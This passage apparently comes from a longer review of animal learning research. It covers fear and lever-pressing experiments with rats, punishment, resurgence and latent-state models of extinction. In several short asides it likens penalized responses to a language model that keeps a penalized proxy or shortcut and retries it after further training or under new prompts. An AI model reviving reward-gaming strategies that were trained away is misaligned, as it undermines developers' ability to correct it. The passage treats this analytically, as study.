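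As in Bouton and Ricker's fear experiment, 0.5 means no fear and 0 means that the rat stopped pressing.

| Light before the tone | End of extinction | First tone after the shocks | Second tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Never paired with shock | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Feared | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

The four shocks restored a good deal of fear, though much of it was gone by the second tone. The feared light prevented most of this return, but the neutral light prevented none of it. Rescorla and Cunningham proposed that the feared light made the rats expect a shock, and that their representation of the shock weakened again when none came.

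*Context, ambiguity, and unlearning* reports that rats in Bouton's laboratory showed reinstatement only if the shocks came in the chamber where they later heard the tone. The previous explanation does not predict this, because a shock in another chamber should restore the representation of shock just as well. Bouton concluded that the rats learn to expect shock in the chamber, and that this expectation brings back the tone's earlier meaning. In support of this, rats that feared the chamber itself more also showed a greater return of fear to the tone.

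Bouton's explanation might also account for the effect of the feared light, if seeing that light without a shock taught the rats that the chamber was safe again. A rat that expects shock from both the light and the chamber makes a larger prediction error when none comes, so its fear of the chamber should weaken more than it would without the light. But the rats shown the feared light pressed the lever about as often before the tone as the others did, so there was no sign that they feared the chamber less. Lever pressing may have been too crude a measure to show a difference.

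Later experiments complicated Bouton's rule about the test chamber. In *Reinstatement of fear to an extinguished conditioned stimulus* (2002), fear also returned when rats were shocked in the chamber where extinction had taken place and then heard the tone in another chamber. Less fear returned if the rats spent time in the extinction chamber without shock before the test. Bouton accepts this as a second route to reinstatement. During extinction, the rat associates the tone with the extinction chamber, so if it later learns to fear that chamber, it fears the tone too.

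Experimenters in Sydney trained rats to avoid the black half of a box and then extinguished that fear. A single shock in a separate chamber, which had not been used for training or extinction, made the rats avoid the black half again when it came 30 seconds after they entered the chamber, but not when it came immediately. Rats shocked immediately also didn't freeze when they returned to the chamber. The shock was the same in both cases, so what the rats learned about its surroundings seems to have made the difference. Yet rats that had 20 minutes in the chamber before the shock avoided the black half again without later freezing in the chamber. Fear of the place where the shock occurred therefore explains much of reinstatement, but not every case.

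### Faster relearning

Napier and colleagues reported in 1992 that rabbits learned to blink at a signal much faster if they had already learned the response and then had it extinguished. The experiment ruled out spontaneous recovery and reinstatement as the cause. If extinction had completely erased the original learning, these rabbits would have learned no faster than untrained ones.

So something must have survived extinction, but it may not have been the association between signal and outcome. The rabbits might have kept a habit of attending to the signal. In the Rescorla-Wagner rule, more attention would mean a higher learning rate, αβ. If αβ had risen from 0.3 to 0.5 during the first training, the first new pairing would raise the association from 0 to 0.5 instead of 0.3, even if extinction had completely erased it. To rule this out, an experimenter would need a comparison signal that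 the animal attends to equally but has never associated with that outcome.

After many extinction trials, rats can relearn a fear or a taste aversion more slowly than they first learned it. This does not show that extinction erased the original learning, because an erased response should be relearned at its original pace. Bouton and Swartzentruber found that moving the animals out of the extinction context reduced this slowing. Extinction learning was apparently still suppressing the response while the new pairings strengthened it.

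### Time and recent events as contexts

Bouton proposes that all these effects depend on context, as renewal does, if context includes the passage of time and recent events. The animal's circumstances gradually change after extinction. On this view, spontaneous recovery is renewal at a new time instead of in a new room. During training, each pairing of signal and food follows other pairings, so the animal can learn that one pairing tends to follow another. When pairings start again after extinction, the first few recreate part of the training context and bring the response back.

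The proposal has made several successful predictions. If the passage of time acts like a change of room, a cue that reminds the animal of extinction should reduce spontaneous recovery as well as renewal, and Cody Brooks found this repeatedly. A change of place combined with a delay should have a larger effect than either alone, and several experiments also found this. Ricker and Bouton (1996) mixed pairings with presentations of the signal alone during relearning. The animals responded strongly on trials after a pairing and weakly on trials after the signal alone.

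Bouton's account surprisingly predicted that a little food during extinction should help keep the response from returning. His laboratory tested this by giving food on one in eight extinction trials. This suppressed the response less than ordinary extinction did, but it slowed later relearning, and a single pairing no longer raised responding on the next trial. If extinction only weakened an association, occasional food should have preserved it and made relearning faster. On Bouton's account, the animals had learned that a pairing could also be part of extinction.

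The proposal that extinguished responses return when the context changes is hard to disprove. A room, a drug, hunger, a date and the last few trials can all count as contexts, so if every return of a response is taken as a sign that some context changed, no observation can count against the proposal. But it also implies that renewal and spontaneous recovery work in the same way. This can be tested, because the same manipulations should then affect both.

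Delaying extinction may reduce spontaneous recovery without reducing renewal. Rescorla found that a longer gap between training and extinction reduced spontaneous recovery. But *Robust renewal after extinction of remotely acquired Pavlovian conditioning* reports that rats showed as much renewal of fear when extinction came 27 days after conditioning as when it came after one day. The two experiments differed in many ways, including that one used food and the other shock. However, *Sex-dependent effects of chronic exercise on cognitive flexibility but not hippocampal Bdnf* cites a study in which changing these intervals altered spontaneous recovery but left renewal about the same.

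The same article cites evidence that lesions of the fornix, a bundle of fibers connected to the hippocampus, can abolish reinstatement but not spontaneous recovery or renewal. Lesions of the hippocampus can abolish renewal but not reinstatement. Defenders of Bouton's proposal could answer that the brain registers places, times and recent shocks by different routes, then uses all of this information to choose between meanings. That is plausible, but they would have to give up the expectation that the effects increase and decrease together, which was the easiest part of the proposal to test.

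### Partial erasure plus inhibition

Andrew Delamater and Frederick Westbrook argued in 2014 that none of these effects requires the original learning to remain intact. In their view, extinction erases part of that learning and adds new inhibition that counteracts the rest.

The two-cue version of the Rescorla-Wagner rule can produce partial recovery if inhibition decays with time, which is how Paskewitz and colleagues simulate spontaneous recovery. In the earlier example, extinction in room B removed half of the tone's strength, and the room's strength of −0.25 cancelled the other half. If the room's inhibition decayed to zero, the response in B would return to 0.25, half its strength when extinction began.

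Recovered responses are usually weak, but that does not establish this view, because Devenport's rule also predicts incomplete recovery while assuming that the animal forgets nothing. The share d/(2d + g) approaches one half as the days go by and never exceeds it. *Prefrontal-hippocampal interactions supporting the extinction of emotional memories* gives another reason to expect weak recovery without erasure. On its account, an animal may inhibit some features of the original experience thoroughly and others only in part, so a new shock brings back only the poorly inhibited features.

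Bouton reports that responding on the first trial of a recovery test can be as strong as at the end of conditioning, although this usually does not last to the second trial. Even a full return would not rule out partial erasure, because a behavioral measure can reach its limit. A rat that has stopped pressing a lever altogether cannot show any more fear by that measure, and a weakened association might still be strong enough to stop the pressing completely.

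Neural evidence may eventually distinguish between the two views. In *Amount of fear extinction changes its underlying mechanisms*, An, Kim and colleagues (2017) examined the prefrontal cortex and amygdala of rats and concluded that inhibition dominates after one extinction session and erasure becomes prevalent after repeated sessions. That change would reconcile much of the conflicting evidence, but other laboratories have found that fear returns in another context even after more than 160 extinction trials, so repetition evidently does not erase everything.

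The best candidate for complete erasure comes from the sea slug *Hermissenda*, a much simpler animal than a mammal. It normally moves toward light, but does so more slowly after light has been paired with rotation. In *Behavioral and neural bases of extinction learning in Hermissenda*, extinction restored the normal approach to light, and the experimenters then found neither spontaneous recovery nor reinstatement. They suggest that the memory was no longer present, at least in its original form. However, they did not test for renewal, and a mammal's memory might also appear erased without a test in a different context.

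### Relapse as a way of searching

Most of this research is about how extinguished responses return. Anselme and Güntürkün (2026), in *Connecting extinction learning in the laboratory and the wild*, ask why animals evolved to behave this way. Pressing a lever that no longer delivers food wastes effort in a laboratory chamber, but in the wild, food often comes back. Bumblebees and elephants leave a feeding site after using it up and return later, and hummingbirds can time their visits to the rate at which a flower refills with nectar. For such animals, permanently giving up on a place that once held food would be a mistake.

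Anselme and Güntürkün explain spontaneous recovery as a return to a source that may have been replenished. They explain reinstatement similarly. Seeds and fruit tend to occur in patches, so an animal that has given up searching and then finds a single piece of food has good reason to start again. If the outcome was a threat, its reappearance is a reason to be vigilant.

For now this is mostly an argument from resemblance between behavior in the laboratory and in the wild, but it makes testable predictions. Nectar feeders, whose food renews itself, should show strong spontaneous recovery, while desert rodents that look for windblown seeds should show less. Anselme and Güntürkün say their account would be wrong if the environments in which species evolved did not shape these effects, or if giving animals other things to do did not reduce them. Evidence for their account would not count against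 Bouton's, since an evolved tendency to search again could work through memory for times and places.

If they are right, part of relapse in animals has a cause that artificial networks lack, though this is an inference from their account and they did not test it. Language models did not evolve from ancestors that survived by returning to flowers. A trained network's weights also do not change while it sits in storage, so time alone cannot restore a penalized proxy as it restores a rat's fear. Anything like spontaneous recovery would require further training or a prompt that differs from those used when the penalty applied. Developers could still unintentionally teach a network to retry abandoned strategies, for instance by training it on tasks in which a strategy that stops earning reward often starts earning it again later.

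## Punished responses in rats

Punishment is the animal procedure closest to a penalty in network training, because the response that brings the shock can still earn food. Psychologists long disagreed about whether punishment weakens the response itself or only suppresses it for a while.

### Recovery after the shocks stop

By the 1930s Edward Thorndike had concluded that reward strengthens a response directly, whereas punishment acts only indirectly, by making behavior more variable. The American psychologist William Estes found it hard to see why two different mechanisms should have evolved. In *Outline of a Theory of Punishment*, Estes (1967) recalls that Thorndike based this conclusion almost entirely on mild punishments, mostly just an indication that a response was wrong. Estes tried electric shock instead and published the results in 1944. Shocks reliably suppressed lever pressing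 in rats, and stronger shocks or longer punishment suppressed it more and for longer. For a time Estes thought punishment might simply be the reverse of reward and weaken the response directly.

The rats' behavior after the shocks stopped did not fit this idea. In one experiment, rats first pressed a lever for food that became available every four minutes. One group had an hour of this training and another had five hours. Both groups then had 40 minutes in which every press brought a shock and no food. A control group with one hour of training spent the same 40 minutes without food or shock. For the next four days, all the rats had the lever for an hour a day, without food or shock. The control rats pressed less each day. The punished rats' pressing recovered, returning to the control rats' level in those with one hour of training and rising above it in those with five.

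If shock only added to the weakening that extinction produces, the punished rats' responding should have kept declining and never crossed the control curve. The crossing is weaker evidence against this than it looks, because the rats that rose above the control level had five times as much training as the controls, and Estes describes no unpunished group with the same training. But the rats with one hour of training, which did match the controls, also recovered.

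Estes considered an explanation that resembles Bouton's later one. Shock is a new stimulus that was absent during training, so when it stops, the rat is back in a situation more like the one where pressing paid. He rejected this because it implied that recovery should be relatively greater after stronger shocks, and the opposite was true. (A defender could answer that stronger shocks also leave more fear behind.)

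His own explanation was that the rats came to fear the box and the lever, and that this fear interrupted their pressing and faded once the shocks ended. Two other results supported this explanation. Shocks that came at intervals, regardless of what the rat was doing, suppressed pressing over a similar course. In another experiment, after ten minutes of punishment, one group of rats spent two hours in the box with the lever removed. When the lever was back, these rats recovered much faster than rats that had stayed out of the box. During those two hours they could have learned that the box was safe, but nothing about pressing, since there was no lever to press.

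All of Estes's punished rats lost their food when the shocks began. Nathan Azrin and William Holz suggested in 1966 that the shock could therefore have become a signal that no food was available, and that its disappearance could have made food seem likely again. In *Aversive control versus stimulus control by punishment*, Shahan, Sutton and colleagues (2023) tested whether shock affected pressing as a signal or because it was unpleasant. Two groups of rats first worked for food while also receiving shocks, so a shock did not mean that food had stopped. A third group first worked for food alone and received shocks only when the food ended, as Estes's rats had. Only the third group showed some evidence that shock was acting as a signal. The other changes in pressing appeared to come from adding or removing an unpleasant event.

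Shahan and colleagues agree that punishment often has temporary effects, but they reject the old inference that punishment must therefore work differently from reward. That inference assumes that reward strengthens a response directly. But a rewarded response also fades once the reward stops, and few people conclude that reward has no real effect.

### When punishment seems permanent

Shock strength explains much of the disagreement among experimenters. Solomon (1964), in *Punishment*, arranges the results for rats, cats and dogs along a scale from about 0.1 to 4 milliamperes. The weakest shocks only attract the animal's attention and can even act as a cue for food. Somewhat stronger shocks suppress the response temporarily, and it then recovers completely. Still stronger shocks leave some lasting suppression, and the strongest stop the response with no observable recovery.

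*Punishment Inhibits an Instrumental Response in Hooded Rats* describes a 1962 experiment in which punished rats that had gone 23 hours without food stopped pressing a lever that had provided it, and did not resume for two weeks. When the experimenters extended the time without food to 47 and then 71 hours, only one of four rats pressed the lever again.

This result doesn't establish erasure, because the rat would behave the same whether it had lost the original learning or kept all of it and remained afraid. Complete suppression, unlike complete extinction, sustains itself, since a rat that never touches the lever never discovers that the shocks have ended. Time and hunger are also only two of the changes that might bring a response back.

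Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel, Killcross and McNally (2018) point out in *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment* that a rat may press a lever less for different reasons. It may have learned that pressing brings shock, or it may have learned to fear the chamber or the lever, which would interrupt whatever it was doing for food. They reserve the word "punishment" for the first kind of learning. That kind is also the relevant one for a training penalty, because the penalty depends on what the network produced.

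Researchers can separate the effects of fear from those of learning about the consequence by giving the rat a second lever that also earns food but never brings a shock. Fear reduces pressing on both levers, whereas learning about the consequence reduces it only on the lever that brings shocks. By this measure, fear contributes most in the early sessions and then declines, because a rat that has stopped pressing spends time in the chamber without being shocked. Estes's punishment lasted only 10 or 40 minutes, so fear probably affected his results more than those of later experiments with several days of punishment.

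### Shock in one room, recovery in another

In 2015, Bouton and Scott Schepers tested whether the effect of punishment depends on the room, as the effect of extinction does. Rats learned to press a lever for food in room A. In room B, their presses still earned food but occasionally also brought a brief shock, and they soon pressed much less. Back in A, they pressed more again (ABA renewal). In a further experiment, the response also returned in a third, neutral room (ABC renewal).

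Another laboratory found the same effect with alcohol instead of food. Campbell, Flanagan and colleagues (2018) used almost the same procedure in a study of inheritance, *Reduced alcohol‐seeking in male offspring of sires exposed to alcohol self‐administration*. Thirty rats learned to press for alcohol in A. In B, half of the rewarded presses, chosen at random, also brought a shock that grew stronger over the sessions. In a final test without alcohol or shocks, the rats pressed more in A than in B.

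Fear of room B could explain all of this, since the rats had received shocks only there. Bouton and Schepers therefore gave both rooms the same history of food and shock. Each rat learned one response in A and received shocks for it in B, and it learned a second response in B and received shocks for that one in A. In the test, each response returned only in the room where the rat had learned it.

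Each room seems to have suppressed the particular response that had brought shocks there, much as Rescorla found when he extinguished two responses in the presence of different stimuli. A general fear of the room, or a general signal that pressing was dangerous there, would have reduced both responses.

In the balanced design, each response returned in the room where the rat had first learned it, so a leftover link between that room and the rewarded response might have contributed. The test in a neutral room avoids this problem but does not rule out fear of B. Separate explanations are still possible for each result, but inhibition of a particular response in a particular room explains both.

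### Punishment and extinction side by side

These experiments show that punished responses return, but not whether they return as readily as extinguished ones. Bouton's laboratory later compared the two procedures using the same training and tests. In the first experiment, 32 male rats pressed a lever in A for 30 minutes a day for six days, and a press earned a pellet about every 30 seconds on average. They then pressed in B for four days, each under one of three conditions.

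| Group | Rats | Food for pressing in B | Shocks in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punished | 12 | As before | For pressing, about every 90 seconds on average |
| Yoked | 12 | As before | Whenever a partner in the punished group got one |
| Extinguished | 8 | None | None |

Each shock was 0.5 milliamperes and lasted half a second. All the rats spent equal time in the room where they were working and in the other room, where they had no lever or food, so the two rooms were equally familiar.

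The yoked rats are the control for fear. Each received the same shocks as its partner, at the same times and in the same room, but regardless of its own behavior. If fear of B alone suppressed pressing there, and relief from that fear alone restored it in A, the yoked rats should have shown both effects. Their pressing dropped when the shocks began, but by the fourth day it was back to about its level at the end of training, and in the final test they pressed equally in both rooms.

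The punished rats continued to press very little in B. Extinction had reduced pressing more on the first day, but by the end the punished rats pressed less than the extinguished rats. The experimenters then gave every rat ten minutes with the lever in each room, without food or shocks. Both groups pressed more in A than in B, by about the same amount, so the deeper suppression in B had not made the punished rats less likely to relapse in A.

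A second experiment tested spontaneous recovery in a single room. After the same training and four days of punishment or extinction, 16 rats spent a week in their home cages. They then returned to the chamber for a session without food or shocks. Both groups pressed more in the first minute than they had in the last minute before the break, and the groups did not differ reliably.

The two kinds of suppression "did not differ reliably", but with so few rats, these experiments might have missed a large difference in durability. By the usual formula, an experiment with groups of 12 and 8 has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.35 standard deviations, and psychologists usually call 0.8 large. The comparison of spontaneous recovery had only 15 usable rats. The experiments are much better evidence that both kinds of response return, because each rat's pressing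 could be compared with its own pressing in another room or before the break.

The experimenters excluded the sixteenth rat because it pressed unusually often throughout the punishment phase, and they excluded another rat from the next experiment for the same reason. Such rats may not be flukes. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues describe work by Nathan Marchant and others in which a large population of rats split into two clusters, one sensitive to punishment and one insensitive, when the shock stayed at a constant strength. The results may therefore apply only to rats that are sensitive to punishment.

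### Slow relearning without erasure

The third experiment showed a clear difference. Another 16 rats were trained and then given either punishment or extinction, all in one room. Pressing then earned food again on the original schedule, without shocks. The experimenters compared each group's three days of relearning with its first three days of training.

The extinguished rats relearned much faster than they had first learned, as animals usually do after extinction, while the punished rats took about as long as they had the first time. The difference was clear even with only seven punished and eight extinguished rats.

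Punishment did not erase the original learning, even though the punished rats relearned at the original pace, as erasure would predict. Rats that had gone through the same punishment procedure showed as much renewal and spontaneous recovery as extinguished rats, which they could not have done if the learning had gone. Slow relearning alone is therefore poor evidence of erasure, both in rats and in a network that is slow to relearn a shortcut after a penalty.

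The experimenters attribute the difference to the circumstances in which each group learned to hold back. An extinguished rat learns to stop pressing when no pellets are coming, so the return of pellets is a change of context that revives the response. A punished rat learns to hold back while pellets are still available, so the return to safe, rewarded pressing is a smaller change and more of its inhibition carries over.

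Two other findings fit this account. Relearning is slower after extinction with occasional food. Also, when experimenters have suppressed a response by cancelling food that would otherwise have arrived, free pellets at the test revive it less than they revive an extinguished response.

Part of the difference may have a simpler explanation, which is that the punished rats had less chance to discover that the rules had changed. An extinguished rat could tell from the first pellet. A punished rat had been able to earn pellets all along, and the change was that shocks, which had come at most about once every 90 seconds, stopped. It would have to press for several minutes to notice, and it was hardly pressing at all. This explanation overlaps with the experimenters' own, but a further test could distinguish them. If rats pressed little only because they had not discovered that the shocks were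 over, a few forced or prompted presses without shock should bring them close to the speed of extinguished rats. If inhibition had carried over into the new phase, they should remain slower.

### When the replacement stops paying

Punishment works better when the animal has another way to get what it wants. Solomon notes that in most experiments where punishment had only a temporary effect, the animal had no alternative and had to risk the shock or go hungry. In 1943, John Whiting and Hobart Mowrer taught animals one route to food and then punished them for taking it. Once the animals had stopped, the experimenters opened a new rewarded route, and the animals never took the old one again.

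When a response that replaced an earlier one is no longer rewarded, the earlier response often returns, which psychologists call resurgence. Trask, Schepers and Bouton (2015), in *Context Change Explains Resurgence After the Extinction of Operant Behavior*, trace one of the first demonstrations to Harold Leitenberg and colleagues in 1970. In the usual procedure, a rat learns to press one lever for food. The first lever then stops delivering food, and a second one starts. When the second lever stops as well, the rat begins to press the first again, although it still delivers no food.

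Resurgence also occurs when the replacement response is still rewarded but becomes painful. Azevedo's (2018) doctoral thesis, *Efeitos da punição de uma resposta alternativa na ressurgência de uma resposta*, reports three experiments with six rats each. In the first, rats learned to press a lever for food, which came on average once every 20 presses. For at least 15 sessions, pressing then earned nothing, but poking the nose into a hole in the opposite wall earned a pellet about every 15 seconds. Finally, each poke had a 50 percent chance of bringing a 0.6-milliampere shock, while poking still earned food on the same schedule.

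The rats' poking immediately fell almost to zero. Their food fell from an average of 3.4 pellets a minute to 0.2, so the replacement response was now both painful and, in practice, unrewarded. Three of the six rats returned to the lever. The other three had still been pressing it often before the shocks began, and they pressed it less afterwards. Azevedo suggests that the shock may have been strong enough to suppress both responses.

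In the second experiment, Azevedo raised the shock in steps from 0.25 to 0.75 milliamperes over seven sessions. This time all six rats returned to the lever, five of them when the shock reached 0.55 or 0.65 milliamperes. Azevedo then repeated the whole sequence with all six rats, and a third time with five of them. Every rat showed resurgence each time, and in the repetitions the resurgence was larger and occurred at lower shock strengths.

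Loss of food may explain much of the resurgence in the first round, because most rats had lost more than half of the food they had been earning by the time they went back to the lever. It explains less of the resurgence in the next two rounds. In the first session with shocks, food fell from 3.48 to 2.26 pellets a minute in the second round and from 3.38 to 2.61 in the third, yet some rats showed their largest resurgence in the third round. The shocks themselves therefore seem to have contributed to the resurgence.

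A third experiment replaced the shocks with 5- to 50-second periods of darkness in which the rat could not earn its reward. Only one of six rats showed resurgence. But the dark periods did not reduce the replacement response, so they hardly worked as punishment, and the result is weak evidence about milder penalties in general.

Azevedo's rats had lost the original response through extinction. Whether a response that was itself punished can resurge is less settled. Okouchi (2015), in *Resurgence of Two-Response Sequences Punished by Point-Loss Response Cost in Humans*, studied undergraduates who touched squares in sequence and lost points for the sequence being eliminated. Azevedo lists this experiment among several in which a punished response resurged, but also cites a rat experiment by Kestner and colleagues in which a strong shock prevented resurgence. Shock strength may again explain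 why the results differ.

### A change of context or a worse option

Trask and colleagues argue that resurgence is a form of renewal. While the rat learns to stop pressing the first lever, it gets food for a second response. That food is part of the context in which the rat learns to stop. When the food ends, the context changes and the rat presses the first lever again.

The evidence is against an older explanation, that the rat was too busy with the replacement to learn that the first lever had stopped working. In one experiment, rats that later showed strong resurgence had pressed the first lever an average of 597 times without reward in a single session, which gave them ample opportunity to learn.

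The context account predicts that the kind of food should matter. Bouton and Sydney Trask tested this with rats that had earned one type of pellet (grain or sucrose) for the first response and the other type for the replacement. In the test, neither response earned anything, but some rats received free pellets at about the rate they had been earning them. Free pellets of the second type prevented resurgence, but rats given the first type returned to the first response as much as rats that received no food. An account based only on how much food arrives cannot explain this, because both types came at the same rate.

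Reducing the food gradually also helps prevent resurgence. Schepers and Bouton gave rats food for the replacement response about every 10 seconds at first, then less often over eight sessions, until it came about every 20 minutes. These rats showed no resurgence when the food stopped. Other rats had the same schedules in reverse order and showed some resurgence, though less than rats that had frequent food throughout. On the context account, both groups had some practice at withholding the original response when food was scarce, but the first group had that practice just before the test.

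The shock experiments are harder to explain by a change of context. Fontes, Todorov and Shahan (2018), in *Punishment of an alternative behavior generates resurgence of a previously extinguished target behavior*, the published version of Azevedo's second experiment, conclude that the overall pattern is difficult to reconcile with this explanation. Shock does change the context, but the change should have been greatest when the rats first felt a shock, and most of them returned to the lever only several sessions later, as the shocks grew stronger. By the third round the rats knew the shocks well, so the change should have been smaller than before, yet it was more effective.

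Fontes and colleagues prefer the main rival, a theory called Resurgence as Choice. It starts from the matching law, a regularity in which animals divide their behavior among options in proportion to what each is worth to them. In its simplest form, the share of behavior that goes to the old response is

V(old) / (V(old) + V(new))

where V(old) and V(new) are the current values of the two responses. If the old response has kept a value of 1 and the replacement is worth 19, the old response gets 1/20 of the behavior, or 5 percent. If shocks reduce the replacement's value to 4, the old response gets 1/5, or 20 percent, although nothing about it has improved. Stronger shocks should produce more resurgence, as they did in the first round. If rats also become more sensitive to shock with experience, as Azevedo's results suggest, weaker shocks should be enough later on.

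The choice theory also has difficulty explaining why the type of food matters. In another experiment, rats had two kinds of session. In one, the first response went through extinction while the replacement response earned one food. In the other, the first response was unavailable and the replacement earned a different food. When the experimenters later gave free food during the test, only the food from the extinction sessions weakened resurgence. Both foods had rewarded the same replacement response, so a difference in that response's value does not readily explain the result. Only the effective food had been present while the rats learned to stop making the first response.

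The two accounts differ over whether the rat ever inhibited the old response. The context account holds that it did, and that the inhibition depends on the food present at the time. The choice theory does not require inhibition, since the old response can disappear simply because something better is available. On both accounts, the old response must keep some strength while it is absent, because a response with no remaining value would not return when its replacement stopped being rewarded.

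## Attempts to make extinction overwrite the original learning

Some experimenters have tried to change the original learning itself, instead of adding more extinction or repeating it in several rooms. In gradual extinction, they make the outcome rarer or weaker in steps before removing it. In the other main method, they briefly remind the animal of what it learned and start extinction soon afterwards, when the memory may be open to change. Latent-state theories offer an explanation for both methods. In these theories, a learner either revises an old memory or starts a new one, depending on how surprising the new experience is.

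### Revising an old state or starting a new one

When an experimenter switches off the shock, the rat hears the same tone in the same chamber and can't see why no shock comes. It could conclude that the tone is less dangerous than it seemed, and revise what it knows. Or it could conclude that the situation has changed, and that its earlier learning is still correct for the earlier situation. A latent state is a hidden situation that a learner infers to explain its experience, and the learner links what it learns to that state.

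*The computational nature of memory modification* describes a learner that identifies the current state by combining two kinds of evidence. In a slightly simplified form, it takes four steps on each trial:

1. It works out how probable each state is before the outcome arrives. Every past trial filed under a state adds 1/(time since that trial) to the state's score, and a completely new state gets a small fixed score, α. Each score divided by the total is the prior, P(state).
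2. It checks how well each state explains the outcome. If a state predicts an outcome of size V and the actual size is r, the likelihood P(r | state) is proportional to exp(−(r − V)²/2σ²), where σ is the amount of random variation the learner expects.
3. It multiplies the two and divides by the total over all states, so P(state | r) = P(state) × P(r | state) / Σ P(s) × P(r | s).
4. It corrects each state's prediction by ΔV = η × P(state | r) × (r − V), where η is the learning rate.

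The last step updates each state with the Rescorla-Wagner rule, but scales the update by the probability that the state was responsible for the trial.

Suppose a rat has had four pairings of a tone with a shock, one minute apart, and has assigned them all to one state, which now predicts a shock of size 1. A minute later the tone sounds again. The old state's score is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 2.08. With α = 0.11, its prior is 2.08/2.19 = 0.95. That leaves 0.05 for a new state, which initially predicts no shock. Let σ and η both be 0.3.

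If no shock comes, the old state's prediction is wrong by 1 and its likelihood is exp(−1/0.18) = 0.0039, against 1 for the new state. Multiplying each likelihood by the state's prior probability gives 0.95 × 0.0039 = 0.0037 for the old state and 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 for the new one, so the probability of the old state drops to 0.0037/0.0537 = 0.07. The old state's prediction falls by only 0.3 × 0.07 × 1 = 0.02. The rat now expects no shock, but nearly everything it learned is still stored under the old state.

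If a shock of half the original size comes instead, it is equally far from the old state's prediction of 1 and the new state's prediction of 0. The old state therefore keeps its probability of 0.95, and its prediction falls by 0.3 × 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.14. This is about seven times as much unlearning as with no shock, although the prediction error is half as large.

| Size of the next shock | Prediction error | Probability of the old state | Change in the old state's prediction |
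|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.1 | 1.00 | −0.03 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.95 | −0.14 |
| 0.125 | −0.875 | 0.23 | −0.06 |
| 0 | −1 | 0.07 | −0.02 |

The old learning changes most when the prediction error is moderate. A small error leaves little to correct, and a large one is better explained by a new state. If the shock weakens in steps, the old state's prediction can fall with it, so no single step produces an error large enough for the animal to infer a new state.

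The theory also explains why extinguished responses return. The prior favors recent trials in the same way as Devenport's rule, so the extinction state gradually loses its advantage over the training state, though recovery should never be complete. *The computational nature of memory modification* acknowledges a few reports of apparently complete recovery, which the theory can't explain. A shock without the tone is evidence that the training state is back, and so is a return to the training room if the learner treats the room as part of what a state predicts.

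Abrupt extinction may still erase some of the original learning. A learner that more strongly prefers few states, or expects more random variation, would assign the first few unrewarded trials to the old state and start a new state only when the errors continued. Under the theory, extinction can therefore involve both erasure and new learning, as Razran proposed.

### Making the outcome rarer

Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2013), in *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*, tested the theory by phasing out shocks during extinction. Rats learned to fear a tone from three pairings with a shock, and the next day they heard the tone 24 times in the same chamber. The standard group received no shocks that day. The gradual group received a shock with tones 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, so the shocks became steadily less frequent. A third group received the same number of shocks in the reverse pattern,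 with tones 1, 6, 10, 13 and 15. This group controlled for the shocks themselves, since occasional shocks during extinction can have effects of their own. No rat received a shock with the last nine tones.

One experiment, with 15 or 16 rats per group, tested for spontaneous recovery 30 days later. Another, with 8 to 12 per group, tested for reinstatement by giving the rats two shocks without the tone on the day after extinction and playing the tone again a day later. The measure of fear was the percentage of time during the tone that the rats spent frozen.

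| Group | End of extinction | 30 days later | End of extinction | After two shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24 | 28 | 13 | 54 |
| Gradual | 30 | 22 | 26 | 32 |
| Reverse | 27 | 34 | 23 | 56 |

The reinstatement result is more convincing. Freezing more than doubled in the standard and reverse groups but rose by only 6 points in the gradual group. Some of that difference may reflect fear of the chamber rather than the tone, because the gradual group also froze less before the tone began. In the other experiment, the standard group's fear rose by only 4 points in a month, so there was little recovery to prevent.

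In the 30-day experiment, the gradual and reverse groups froze more than the standard group on the day after extinction, which may mean that their fear was less thoroughly extinguished. Yet the gradual group froze least a month later. This is odd because a weakened association should stay weak, not keep weakening while a rat sits in its home cage. The next-day test gave every rat four more tones without shock, which may explain part of the decline.

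The simple theory also does not fully predict the effect of the order of the shocks. Both groups received the same number of shocks, and a learner that only compares each trial with an average cannot detect a trend. Gershman and colleagues accept that a successful model would have to include how the frequency of shocks changes over time.

### Making the outcome weaker

An earlier experiment with rabbits had reduced the strength of the unpleasant outcome instead of its frequency, and the response still recovered between sessions. Kennedy, Lee and colleagues had more success with rats in *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain* (2024). They first paired a tone with a 0.8-milliampere shock four times. On each of the next three days, the gradual group had eight more pairings, with the shock reduced to 0.4, then 0.2, then 0.1 milliamperes, while the standard group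 heard the tone without shock. Both groups then had sessions of the tone alone, followed by a test two or three weeks later.

In four experiments, each with about eight rats per group, the gradual group was compared with the standard group and various controls:

| Experiment | Additional controls | Spontaneous recovery in gradual group | Reinstatement in gradual group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Less (d = 1.16) | Not tested |
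| 2 | No extinction on the first three days | No significant difference from standard | Less |
| 3 | Same shocks in scrambled order | No significant difference | Less (d = 1.33) |
| 4 | 0.1-milliampere shocks from the start | Less (d = 0.98) | No significant difference |

The d values give the difference in standard deviations. The first looks large but is very imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.04 to 2.28. Every experiment that included both tests found a significant benefit on only one of the two. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that recovery was sometimes too low for a difference to appear, which is plausible but also a convenient way to explain the null results. Their best evidence comes from pooling the ordinary gradual and standard groups from all six experiments (46 and 47 rats, respectively). The groups ended extinction with similar levels of fear, and the gradual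 rats then showed less spontaneous recovery, with d = 0.89 and an interval from 0.48 to 1.30.

In Experiment 3, the scrambled group received the same weak shocks as the gradual group (0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 milliamperes), but in mixed order each day. These rats showed as much reinstatement as the standard group, so weak shocks alone do not prevent it. Experiment 4 tested whether the weakest shock taught the rats that shocks had become harmless. If so, going straight from 0.8 to 0.1 milliamperes should have worked as well as the gradual reduction. But the direct drop did not protect against spontaneous recovery, whether the rats had one day or three days of 0.1-milliampere shocks.

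Popik and colleagues, at another laboratory, had found that a sudden change to 0.1 milliamperes did reduce both renewal and spontaneous recovery. But their rats had learned with 0.5 milliamperes rather than 0.8, so the drop was smaller. Judging by the worked example, this difference could matter a lot. If 0.8 milliamperes counts as 1, then 0.5 counts as 0.625 and 0.1 as 0.125. The old state's probability after the first weak shock is then 0.23 for a rat trained at 0.8 milliamperes but 0.84 for a rat trained at 0.5.

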